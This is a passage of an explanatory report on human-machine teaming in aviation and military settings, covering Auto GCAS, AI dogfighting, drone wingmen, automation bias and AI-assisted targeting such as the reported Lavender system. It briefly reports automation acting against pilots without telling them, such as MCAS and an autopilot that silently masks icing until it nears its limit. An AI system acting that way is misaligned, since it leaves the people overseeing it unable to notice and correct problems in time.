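In August 2024 the FAA issued *System Safety Assessments*, a broad rule on safety analysis that deals mainly with hidden failures, jammed controls and inconsistent requirements for different systems. The rule lists four safety board recommendations that it addresses, the latest from 2014, but does not list any of the seven from 2019. Under guidance issued with the rule, manufacturers should identify and justify the assumptions in their analyses, which would include assumptions about pilots, but a general duty to justify assumptions is weaker than an agreed way to test them.

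European regulators published a memorandum in 2022 on human factors in these hazard assessments. But GAMA found in 2023 that manufacturers still had no guidance for systematically checking their assumptions about crews. It asked the industry to write that guidance and to measure representative pilots' response times, including the effect of surprise. GAMA's *Flight Deck Human Factors Working Group* lists a December 2024 method for predicting crew errors.

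A year later, GAMA published *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025), a voluntary guide to choosing the pilots. Regulators already expected a representative group, but nobody had set out in detail how to select one. GAMA describes airline pilots as generally the closest match to the people who will fly the aircraft, and advises manufacturers to involve them while the design can still change. It also warns that a representative group is expensive and hard to assemble.

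## From tool to teammate: the idea and its tests

At Nagoya and on the 737 MAX, pilots and automatic systems pushed the nose in opposite directions. Two human pilots working against each other would probably say something, and crew resource management trains them to do so. These automatic systems gave no clear warning of the conflict and could not detect what the pilots were trying to do. Well before the MAX, such conflicts had led researchers to ask what an automatic system would need to work as a member of a crew.

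The comparison of computers to colleagues is older than cockpit computers. Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, traces it to J.C.R. Licklider, who in 1960 wanted people to think with a computer as they would with a colleague whose abilities complemented their own. Two years later, Douglas Engelbart instead described the computer as a tool that, along with other tools, methods and skills, makes a person more capable. Researchers still disagree about which description designers should follow.

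The practical case for teams came from the weaknesses of dividing up work in advance. Fitts's list assigned each task to a person or a machine, and later schemes let the assignment change during the job. In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) argue that neither approach accounts for how one party's actions depend on the other's. They borrow the example of a duet, in which each player needs all the skills of a soloist and must also follow and cue a partner.

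### What joint work requires

In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (2004), Klein, Woods and colleagues started from how people coordinate. Coordination requires, among other things, mutual predictability, because people can't plan their own actions without some idea of what their partners will do. Flight management systems often failed this requirement, as their automation surprises showed. A machine that adapts to its user can be even harder to predict, because its behavior keeps changing.

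Partners must also be *directable*: each must be able to adjust what the other does as conditions change. Klein and colleagues suggested limits that people could alter while a system was running, without rewriting its software. The coastguard operator, for example, might forbid the aircraft to search with less than a third of a tank of fuel, then relax the limit when a lifeboat is in sight. That aircraft was not directable when it mattered, because its holding mode accepted no new route.

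*Common ground* is the knowledge and assumptions that partners share. During an Army exercise that Klein and colleagues observed, a critical event appeared on a large display that the whole staff could see. The brigade commander could not tell from the display whether one officer had noticed the event, so he phoned to check.

All this rests on what Klein and colleagues call a Basic Compact, a usually unspoken agreement to work towards a shared goal and to warn the others before dropping out. A driver rushing someone to hospital may turn on the hazard lights to warn other drivers not to expect normal driving. Automation often gives no such warning. When ice makes one wing produce less lift than the other, an autopilot may compensate without alerting the crew until it nears its limit. The pilots then have to take over an aircraft that is already hard to control.

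Klein and colleagues did not think any machine of 2004, or any in prospect, could fully meet these requirements. They thought a machine might at best be a partner in the way a young child or novice is. Language models have since removed one obstacle, because they can describe a plan and discuss goals in ordinary words. But describing a plan makes a system more predictable only if the system then follows it.

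### Picking up a hose

Johnson and colleagues turned these ideas into a design method. Designers list the steps of a task and what each requires. They then rate, on a colour scale from green to red, how well each party could perform each step and how much the other could help. Wherever help is possible, they work out what each party must be able to observe, predict and direct. Help may be essential, as when an object is too heavy for one robot, or it may be optional but make the work faster or more reliable.

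They used the method in a 2013 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Each team operated a simulated humanoid robot over a link with a delay of at least half a second. One task included picking up a hose.

| Step | Robot | Operator | What the design had to provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise the hose | Could not | Could do it easily | Video for the operator, and a virtual hose that the operator could drag into place to show the robot where the real one was |
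| Walk to it | Could balance and place its feet | Could add little to balance because of the delay | Reliable walking software |
| Position the hand | Could, but not reliably | Could, but not reliably | A preview of the arm's movement that the operator could correct |
| Check the grip | Could not | Could, from the right angle | A movable view of the scene, because the hand hid the hose from the robot's camera |

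The team first tried to automate the grasping and lifting by recording a successful attempt and replaying it. This kept failing because the robot could not check its own grip and the operator had no chance to check it during the replay. Playing the recording one step at a time let the operator see a problem coming, but the operator could only abort. The version that worked also let the operator change, repeat or skip a step.

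In the contest's five hose runs, the team used about 50 of these recorded sequences. Only half ran without intervention, and eight failed, but the operator recovered from all eight. The operator gave 99 per cent of arm commands by dragging a virtual arm. The other 1 per cent controlled individual joints, and without that option the team would have failed three of the five runs. A designer who looked only at how often people used each control might have removed joint control.

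The team won with 52 points, against 39 for the runner-up, in a field of 26. The result is encouraging, but the method's inventors were using it themselves, and the teams also differed in software and operators. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that a creative designer could have come up with the same features without it.

### The National Academies review

A National Academies committee defines a human-AI team as one or more people and one or more AI systems that must collaborate and coordinate to complete a task. A soldier's map is not a teammate under this definition because it cannot collaborate or coordinate. The members need not be equal, and the committee accepts the general view that a person should be in charge. It expects such a team to outperform a person or an AI system alone only if people can understand and predict the system, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions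 with its input, and control it in time.

The committee found four gaps in the research:

- Studies often tested the AI system by itself, and paid too little attention to how a team's work changes over shifts and software updates.
- Many measures of performance did not reflect military work, in which delays and mistakes can be very costly.
- Evaluations did not properly assess how well an AI system supports and coordinates with its partners.
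- Existing models described teams but could not predict how well a particular design would work.

One measure it proposed compares the time an AI system needs to resolve an uncertainty with the time available. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, so a system that took 50 seconds to identify the track would have left them about ten seconds to decide. Another is the *over-promise rate*, the share of situations in which a system falls short of what its users expect. A plain wristwatch has a low rate because people expect it only to tell the time.

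Most of the evidence also comes from artificial settings. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon et al., 2025) cites a review of 76 studies of people teamed with autonomous systems, and most of those studies took place in laboratories.

### A computer in a drone crew

One of the most thorough experiments replaced a crew member with a computer program. The US Air Force's research laboratory built a *synthetic teammate* that simulated human memory and reasoning and could follow typed English, with a vocabulary of 58,000 words. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) tested it as the pilot of a simulated drone. A human navigator chose the route, and a human photographer took pictures of 11 or 12 targets per mission. For each target, the crew had to use text messages to pass information from the navigator to the pilot, agree on height and speed between the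 pilot and photographer, and get the photographer's confirmation of a good picture.

Thirty crews each flew five missions of up to 40 minutes. The pilot was the computer in ten crews, an inexperienced person in another ten, and a trained experimenter in the remaining ten. The experimenter followed a script for requesting and passing on information at the right moment.

| Average result | Computer pilot | Inexperienced pilot | Trained experimenter |
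|---|---|---|---|
| Team score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at targets | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Status updates among the crew | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |

Crews with the computer scored about as well overall as crews with a novice, and the difference was not statistically significant. But they were less efficient at targets, and their team scores fell over the five missions while those of the experimenter's crews rose. Cooke and colleagues traced the weakness to communication. Crews with the computer volunteered less information and had to repeat more requests. People in the other crews needed to ask fewer questions as they learned what their partners wanted, but this did not happen in crews with the computer.

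Before it was tested with people, the program scored 889 in 120 runs with simple simulated partners, which was above the human average. With human partners it scored 608, even though Cooke and colleagues had given them templates for phrasing their messages. Testing an AI system without people can therefore badly overestimate how well it will work with them, as the National Academies later warned.

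The results may also overstate the computer's performance. In four of its 50 missions, technical faults stopped it from interacting with the crew, and Cooke and colleagues replaced those scores with statistical estimates. That is reasonable for studying coordination, but anyone deciding whether to fly with such a pilot would want to count the failures. The program is also much less capable than current language models, so its scores are weak evidence of what an AI pilot could do in 2026. The more lasting result is the trained experimenter's lead over the novice, which suggests that timely communication matters a great deal, although the experimenter also knew the task better.

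### Are two better than one?

People usually assume that a person and an AI system will do better together than either would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this by pooling 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the person alone, the AI alone and the combination. The paper expressed each result as *Hedges' g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary.

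On average, the human-machine combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the person or the machine was better alone (g = −0.23). On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 would put the combination 2.3 points below the better of the two.

| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
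| Creating text, images or other open-ended content | 0.19, not significantly different from zero |
| Person better than the AI | 0.46 |
| AI better than the person | −0.54 |

The gain on creative tasks came from only 34 results and could be due to chance, although the difference between creative tasks and decisions was significant. The most important factor was whether the person or the AI was better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same method for two tasks, with an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time on both. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. People identifying birds were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI.

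If the person's and the AI's errors were independent, at least one of them would have classified 88 per cent of the hotel reviews and 95 per cent of the birds correctly. People working with the AI came close to that limit with the birds but fell far short with the reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the machine. This is a problem for supervision, because people are most likely to supervise an AI system when it is better than they are.

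More than 95 per cent of the systems advised a person, who then made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance, so the analysis provides little evidence about the kind of teamwork that Klein and Johnson had in mind. An average score also gives all errors equal weight. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that it may be worth including a person who catches rare mistakes with terrible consequences, even if average accuracy falls.

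### Results with newer models

Most of those experiments predate modern chatbots. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a new analysis in *AutoAnalysis*, limited to generative AI and covering 420 papers. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked samples of 30 at each stage. Combinations of people and AI again beat people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of the two, by 0.35. The loss looks larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap. Combinations did better where the person and the AI handled different parts of the work. This somewhat supports designing the division of labour, though other differences between the experiments could explain the result.

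Practice may also help. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the papers from the first meta-analysis and found tentative evidence of better results when people learned afterwards whether an answer had been right. Explanations from the AI were associated with gains when people got this feedback and with losses when they did not. An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, and people need to see outcomes to learn which explanations to believe.

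*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, November 2026) found a clear exception to the general pattern. The study analysed 667 people's answers to questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People alone were right 55.5 per cent of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4o 71 per cent, and Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B 39 per cent. Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points, enough to beat GPT-4o alone. Working with Llama raised it by 16 points, even though Llama alone was less accurate than the people. People also improved on questions that the AI could not answer by itself, so they were not merely copying its answers.

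The participants could talk with these models. Riedl and Weidmann also applied the same analysis to an older experiment, in which 1,621 people received fixed advice with an explanation. Those people did worse than they would have alone on every question the AI got wrong. Conversation may make it easier to find errors, although the two experiments also used different tasks and AI systems. Both chat models date from 2024, and a current model would probably get most of these questions right, leaving a person little to add.

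### The argument over "teammate"

The word has spread from research into official use, including for drone wingmen and in the European aviation regulator's levels of AI. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman wants designers to drop it for terms such as "supertools" and "active appliances". The National Academies quote his worry that people promised a perfect teammate will be "misled, deceived, and disappointed". He also argues that the word obscures who is responsible. A digital camera can automate focus and exposure and still leave the photographer in control without being thought of as a teammate.

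The National Academies reply that a teammate does not have to be human or have equal authority. Armed forces have long worked with animals, and a search dog is useful partly because it searches differently from a person. As machines become more capable, their actions affect people's work in more ways, and designers have to plan for that whether or not they call the machine a teammate.

There is little evidence on whether calling a machine a "teammate" changes how people work with it. In an earlier experiment from the synthetic-teammate project, researchers told some navigators and photographers that their human pilot was a computer. Those crews liked the pilot more and found the work easier, but they planned less and handled targets less efficiently. Beliefs about a partner can evidently change how people work, but this experiment compared "human" with "computer" rather than "teammate" with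 "tool".

*To LLM, or Not to LLM* (2026), a study of designers and developers, supports Shneiderman on responsibility. When an AI model began to seem like a collaborator, one participant said, "it's not obvious who owns the outcome anymore." Some participants delayed or avoided using capable systems for this reason, so the word "teammate" may lead to too little use as well as too much trust. They found the idea of a teammate more helpful in brainstorming, where a bad suggestion does little harm.

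In practice the two sides often want the same design. Johnson and colleagues called their robot a teammate, but their winning system was largely a set of previews and controls for a remote operator, which is close to what Shneiderman recommends. The two sides differ more over initiative. Klein and colleagues wanted machines that could negotiate goals and direct a person's attention, while Shneiderman wants the person to keep control. Aviation already allows some machine initiative without calling the machine a colleague. When a collision-avoidance system and an air traffic controller give conflicting instructions, pilots normally follow the system. This works because the rules specify when the machine takes precedence, and designers of a "teammate" or a "supertool" would have to specify that too.

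## Military AI in the air and in targeting: collision avoidance, drone wingmen and machine advice

Since 2014, the US Air Force has equipped F-16 fighters with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). It can take control without the pilot's approval, steer the aircraft away from the ground and then return control to the pilot. The system follows fixed rules and does not learn, but it shows what it takes for pilots to accept a machine that overrides them.

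### The last second and a half

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground. They may faint in a hard turn, lose track of which way is up, or concentrate on a target for too long. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* cites Air Force statistics that attribute 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. Warnings had not solved the problem. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) points out that an unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning, and a disoriented pilot may respond wrongly.

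Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* describes a student who lost consciousness in a turn at more than eight times the force of gravity. The jet fell from an altitude of more than three miles to below 4,400 feet in seconds, while the instructor called over the radio for the student to recover. Less than four seconds before it would have hit the ground, the aircraft rolled upright and climbed.

Auto GCAS predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. To recover, it always rolls the aircraft to wings level and then climbs at 5 G. Koltai, Ho and colleagues write in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* that this manoeuvre starts when only 1.5 seconds remain to avoid hitting the ground.

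Earlier designers had set this margin as a height. A simplified calculation shows why time works better. An aircraft diving at angle γ and a steady speed v, which pulls up at n times the force of gravity, loses this much height before it levels out:

h = (v²/g) × ln[(n − cos γ) / (n − 1)]

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity. The table applies the formula to a 5-G recovery at 450 knots and leaves out the time needed to roll and build up the pull.

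| Dive angle | Height lost in the pull-up | Height lost in the 1.5-second margin | Height at which the recovery starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 degrees | 70 feet | 200 feet | 270 feet |
| 30 degrees | 590 feet | 570 feet | 1,160 feet |
| 45 degrees | 1,270 feet | 800 feet | 2,070 feet |

A system that always acted at 2,070 feet would make low flying impossible, and one that always acted at 270 feet would be far too late in a steep dive.

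The 1.5 seconds came from flight tests. Pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety so researchers could tell whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. Engineers called the time between that limit and the last possible recovery the *nuisance budget*. A recovery that starts within it does not feel premature to the pilot, because the pilot would already have pulled up.

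### Why preventing crashes came third

Auto GCAS's designers ranked preventing a collision third among their requirements. The first is that the system must not harm the pilot or aircraft, for example by causing a loss of control. The second is that it must not interfere with the mission, which may include flying low, attacking ground targets and flying in close formation.

This order makes sense because pilots can switch the system off. Suppose one version could prevent 98 per cent of these crashes but interrupted so many attacks that pilots switched it off for half their flying. If crashes were equally likely with it on or off, it would prevent 49 per cent. A version that could prevent only 90 per cent, but that pilots always left on, would save many more people. In practice the engineers did not have to give up much protection, since they designed Auto GCAS to prevent up to 98 per cent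 of the accidents in the historical record.

The system was working by the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme before it reached squadrons because accident data seemed to show little need for it. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that the analysis had counted accidents without the flying hours needed to turn them into rates. Once he added the hours, he saw that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft came from neither combat nor mechanical failure. In later tests the system performed 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure, which gives 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about one recovery in 550 would fail under similar conditions.

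By the latest count, Auto GCAS has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, already more than the 10 lives the US Air Force had predicted it would save over the F-16's remaining service. The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli business gave the count in December 2026 when she announced that Israel would fit the system to its own F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Aviation Week (2026) reports that the US Navy will also adopt the system.

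The count comes from the manufacturer and covers only successes. Mapes's complaint about denominators applies here too, because calculating a success rate requires the number of crashes the system failed to prevent. But some individual cases are hard to dispute, because an unconscious pilot could not have recovered from the dive.

### How pilots came to trust it

ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021) describes "fierce resistance" from pilots during the development of Auto GCAS. Lyons, Koltai and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots who had flown with the system. These pilots cared most about not getting false alarms. They also trusted the system because they had seen it work and because it recovers the aircraft with a manoeuvre that pilots already learn in training. Two arrows on the pilot's display move towards each other as the danger grows and meet when the recovery starts, so the manoeuvre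 should not surprise the pilot.

Boeing's MCAS also moved an aircraft against its pilots' wishes, but it relied on one sensor, acted repeatedly and did not appear in the pilots' manual.

Eleven of the test pilots marked on a graph how much they had trusted Auto GCAS at first and later, compared with how capable they thought it was. They tended to start with too little trust and end with only slightly too little. Because the pilots estimated the system's capability themselves, the graph shows only that their trust came to roughly match their beliefs, which could have been wrong. Most said they would accept a machine that acts first and then informs the person, which is level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale.

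The interviews also revealed possible problems. Some pilots thought Auto GCAS would help their colleagues but that they did not need it themselves. Three of the 15 said it would change how they flew, and one had already felt more comfortable flying lower. Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023), in *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, note that people whose cars had anti-lock brakes similarly drove faster and closer to the car in front.

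Test pilots disagreed about the arrows because a pilot could use them either to pull up before the system does or to judge how much lower it is possible to go. Koltai and colleagues proposed a simulator experiment to compare the heights flown with and without the arrows.

For *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed ordinary F-16 pilots during the system's first years in service, because people who had worked on it might be expected to like it. These pilots generally trusted the system to an appropriate degree and remained somewhat sceptical. They did not think less of a colleague whose aircraft the system had saved, which the researchers had not anticipated. The study also found that the arrows might change how pilots fly.

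### AI in a dogfight

Auto GCAS controls an aircraft for a few seconds and performs one manoeuvre. DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme let software trained by machine learning fly a fighter through whole engagements. It used the X-62A, an F-16 modified to imitate other aircraft, with safety pilots aboard who could take over.

DefenseScoop (2024) reports that the X-62A made 21 test flights for ACE between December 2022 and September 2023. The software first flew defensive manoeuvres against a piloted F-16, then nose-to-nose attacks. The two aircraft came as close as 2,000 feet, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*.

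DARPA did not reveal who won the dogfights. Breaking Defense (2024) explains that the programme used dogfighting as a demanding test of whether people could trust AI to fly a fighter. Engineers wrote safety rules into the software and sometimes changed it within a day. The AI did not break human pilots' norms for safe flight, and AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* reports that the safety pilots never had to take over.

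This was an achievement, but after 21 flights without a takeover we can be 95 per cent confident only that a safety pilot would need to take over on fewer than about one flight in seven. That estimate assumes the same software flew every time. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical code over the 21 flights, so the early flights are weak evidence about the final version.

AIAA's *Air Force Demonstrates Missile Evasion Using Onboard Tactical AI* (February 2026) relayed a report that AI aboard an experimental jet had evaded a simulated missile. The Air Force has also modified ordinary F-16s so that AI can fly them. According to DARPA, engineers automated the flight controls and sensors without changing the aircraft's core software. In *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (July 2026), Stassis reported that autonomy tests had begun.

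A pilot supervising an AI that flies the aircraft has to divide attention between the AI and other tasks. Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, studied this during live combat manoeuvres. They tracked where participants looked while working on other combat tasks as an autonomous system appeared to be flying the aircraft. An aid that helped participants divide their attention improved their task performance, reduced their workload and increased their trust, though the extra trust is useful only if the AI is reliable enough to justify it.

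### Commanding a drone wingman

The US Air Force plans to send uncrewed jets, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, into battle beside its fighters. It has ordered two designs, General Atomics' FQ-42 and Anduril's FQ-44, and wants at least 500 aircraft by 2032. Trevithick (2026) reports in *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones* that F-22 pilots are due to be the first to command the drones from the air.

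The drone's software flies it while the pilot gives orders, mainly through a tablet-like touchscreen in the cockpit. This is supervisory control, and the pilot may be doing it while flying a fighter and avoiding missiles.

Trials have shown that a fighter pilot can control drone wingmen. At a training event in Florida, an F-16 pilot and an F-15E pilot each controlled two XQ-58A drones (Hodges, 2025, *Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms*). Past proposals have ranged from three to eight drones per fighter, and Trevithick writes that it is not entirely clear how many the Air Force now expects one person to manage.

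The number matters more than it might seem. Suppose each drone needs a decision from the pilot about once every two minutes, at unpredictable moments, and each decision takes 10 seconds. The standard formula for a queue with one server gives the average wait:

wait = (share of time busy × 10 seconds) ÷ (2 × share of time free)

| Drones | Pilot's time spent on decisions | Average wait before the pilot turns to a request |
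|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 1.7 seconds |
| 8 | 67% | 10 seconds |
| 11 | 92% | 55 seconds |

Going from three drones to eight makes the average wait for the pilot's response six times as long and leaves the pilot with a third of their time for everything else. A trial with two drones would show little of this. Real requests would also tend to arrive together, because several drones may meet the same enemy at once.

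PsyPost reports that in a study of fighter pilots working with several drones, one unreliable drone raised the pilots' workload, while pilots who trusted the drones more reported a lower workload. The researchers found no sign that a bad experience with one drone reduced trust in the others. That is encouraging if only one drone is faulty, but if they all run the same software, a mistake by one may be a good reason to trust the others less. One of the researchers, Joseph Lyons, cautioned that the result needed replication.

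On 1 December 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition official, told a training conference that operators already faced a "massive cognitive load". He warned that once the service connects all its aircraft and sensors, "we risk drowning people in the data". He wanted the pilot's decisions to be as intuitive as using a phone, where a simple screen hides complicated electronics. He also wanted crews to make their mistakes in simulators first.

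*As fighter pilots prepare to command drone wingmen* (Sampson, 2026) describes a BAE Systems helmet intended to make the pilot a one-person command centre. But any display simple enough to use in combat has to leave out most of the data, and software will determine much of what is omitted. The coastguard operator's simple main page, for example, omitted the figure that would have exposed the stuck fuel gauge. Highlighting one target among hundreds of tracks is also a form of machine advice, even if the display looks like a map.

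### Friend or enemy? An experiment in nine countries

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how people respond to machine advice in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They recruited representative samples totalling 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain.

The participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy. After their first answer, many received a recommendation from either a human analyst or an AI system. The researchers described some advisers as thoroughly tested and others as less so. Participants could then keep or change their answers, which let the researchers see when the advice influenced their decisions.

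People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice, a tendency known as *algorithm aversion*. Those with a little more knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which then levelled off among people with the most knowledge and experience. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. Reliance also depended on the difficulty of the task, people's self-confidence and how the adviser's testing was described.

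The experiment suggests, but does not establish, that a short introduction to AI could lead military recruits who trust it too little to trust it too much. The researchers measured people's experience of AI rather than assigning it, so the more experienced participants may have differed in other ways, such as education. The participants were also members of the public, with no training in the task and no lives at stake.

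The Auto GCAS pilots did not show the same rise and fall in trust. They moved from too little trust to roughly the right amount. But they had years of direct experience with one system and could see at once whether it had worked, while an analyst who approves a target may never learn whether the identification was correct.

### What is known about people who review targets

The best-known allegations about human review concern Israel's war in Gaza. Israel's military has publicly described using a system called the Gospel to produce targets quickly. In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 and its partner Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham into a second system, Lavender, which reportedly rated how likely individuals were to belong to an armed group. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in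 the war.

These officers said that after a check of several hundred names found Lavender right about 90 per cent of the time, the army allowed them to adopt the system's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

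The officers gave a detailed account of their own work, but no outside body has published the records that would confirm it. The Guardian's report that week used testimony from the same six people, so it was not independent confirmation. The 20 seconds also covered only one stage of the process. Other people may have reviewed a strike later, though they could catch a mistaken identity only by looking at the evidence for who the target was.

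If the account is accurate, the check could have caught very few mistakes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people on a list are not militants, and 95 of those 100 are men. Confirming that each person is a man removes five names and leaves 95 wrong ones. Spending two minutes on the same check would not help much. The reviewer needs evidence the machine did not use, or time to examine the evidence it used.

Some commentary presents such cases with more certainty than the evidence supports. *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High-Tempo Military Operations* (Mackiewicz, 2026) lists seven episodes in which automation or AI allegedly contributed to harm, and presents a false-positive rate of 10 to 20 per cent for Lavender as settled. The table shows what is and is not established about four cases.

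| Case | Established | Alleged or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Gaza, from 2023 | Israel used software to help produce targets | That officers approved people on Lavender's lists in about 20 seconds, and that about one in ten was a mistake |
| Iraq and Syria, February 2024 | A US official told Bloomberg that AI had helped find targets for air strikes and that people checked its output | How long they took and what they could see |
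| Kabul, August 2021 | A US drone strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children, and an Air Force review blamed human errors, confirmation bias and poor communication | Mackiewicz's claim that automated analysis misclassified their car |
| Libya, 2020 | UN experts reported the use of Kargu-2 drones that could attack without a link to an operator | Whether any drone selected and attacked a person by itself |

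The Kabul drone strike is a reason not to assume that human judgement is the safe alternative to machine advice. People watched the car for about eight hours and still saw what they expected to see. More time helps only if someone uses it to look for evidence that the target is wrong.

### What the US directive requires

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is the main American policy on autonomous weapons. The department issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator.

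The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop, though commentators often say it does. A commander might exercise judgement by deciding where, when and against what to activate a weapon, and then leave each shot to the machine.

Other provisions read like human factors requirements. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls easily, see the system's status, and follow clear procedures to switch it on and off. Testers must try the weapon under realistic conditions. The weapon must keep to the time and area the commander intended or, if it cannot, stop or prompt the operator for instructions.

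Senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before use. The directive exempts some weapons from that review, including supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if they target only objects, not people. The deputy secretary can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

It is uncertain whether the directive's 2023 text had changed by December 2026. The directive is department policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without new legislation. A law passed in December 2023 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days of changing the directive, but Congress does not have to publish the notice.

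The United States and China discussed the issue when Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. China's account, quoted in Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), called for AI to remain "always under human control".

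The word "involved" could describe both the officer with 20 seconds per name and one who spends a day on the evidence. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden reached a narrower and clearer agreement that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

### Is there time to approve each action?

One argument against requiring a person to approve every shot is that drone attacks come too fast. *'It's not science fiction'* (Barrett, 2026) reports on a September panel where Michael Hiatt of Epirus, which makes anti-drone weapons, described mass drone attacks that leave only seconds to respond. Hiatt expected people to begin in the loop and eventually move outside it. The panellists also warned that enemies might use fast, reckless AI agents with less oversight, and one, Colton Wood, said defences had to evolve with the threat.

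The arithmetic supports the argument about speed in some cases. If 60 drones reach a base within two minutes and an operator needs 10 seconds to approve each shot, the operator can approve only 12 shots. Five operators could cover all 60 drones only if they divided the targets perfectly and never hesitated, and they would have almost no time to notice if one of the 60 was a friendly aircraft. Hiatt has a commercial interest in selling such defences, but the problem would exist whether or not Epirus did.

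This argument is much weaker for many other targets. A person at a known address or a building on a list will often still be there in an hour. The pressure then comes largely from the attacker's own software, which proposes targets faster than people can examine them. Commanders can reduce that pressure by hiring more analysts or approving fewer strikes. Mackiewicz proposes mandatory human verification for lethal action, particularly where civilians may die, and independent boards to investigate AI failures. The verification rule would need to specify what the reviewer must examine, since even the limited checks by the Lavender officers could count as verification.

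In his December speech, Cropsey offered a compromise, faster decisions without recklessness, with the phrase "speed kills, wear a seatbelt". One way to achieve this is to have a person decide earlier. A commander can set the area, the hours, the kind of target and the maximum number of shots before an attack begins, when there is still time to think and consult others.

Auto GCAS shows that advance permission can work when people have no time to approve an action. The Air Force agreed to the recovery manoeuvre years before the student fainted. But engineers could define the danger precisely, because the aircraft was either going to hit the ground or not, and they could test the response 1,670 times. A mistaken recovery would usually annoy the pilot and waste a few seconds, whereas a mistaken shot may kill someone. Whether a person is a lawful target also depends on facts beyond terrain data.

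How much a commander can responsibly decide in advance therefore depends on what else might be in the area. Permission to shoot down small drones over a closed airfield for one hour covers a situation the commander can largely foresee. The same permission over a town, where police, news crews and ambulance services may also be flying drones, would leave the machine to make distinctions the commander had not considered.

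## Learning systems and smaller crews in civil aviation

Unlike Auto GCAS, learned software does not follow written rules, and manufacturers now want to use it in airliners. They also want to let one pilot fly alone during cruise while the other sleeps, which would remove the person who catches many errors.

### Behaviour that nobody wrote down

Airliner software normally starts with written requirements. For the fuel alert in the earlier example, one requirement might be to warn the crew when the two fuel figures differ by more than 600 kilograms. A programmer writes a few lines of code, and testers try 599 and 601 kilograms. An inspector can trace the requirement to the code and tests, and question any line that serves no requirement.

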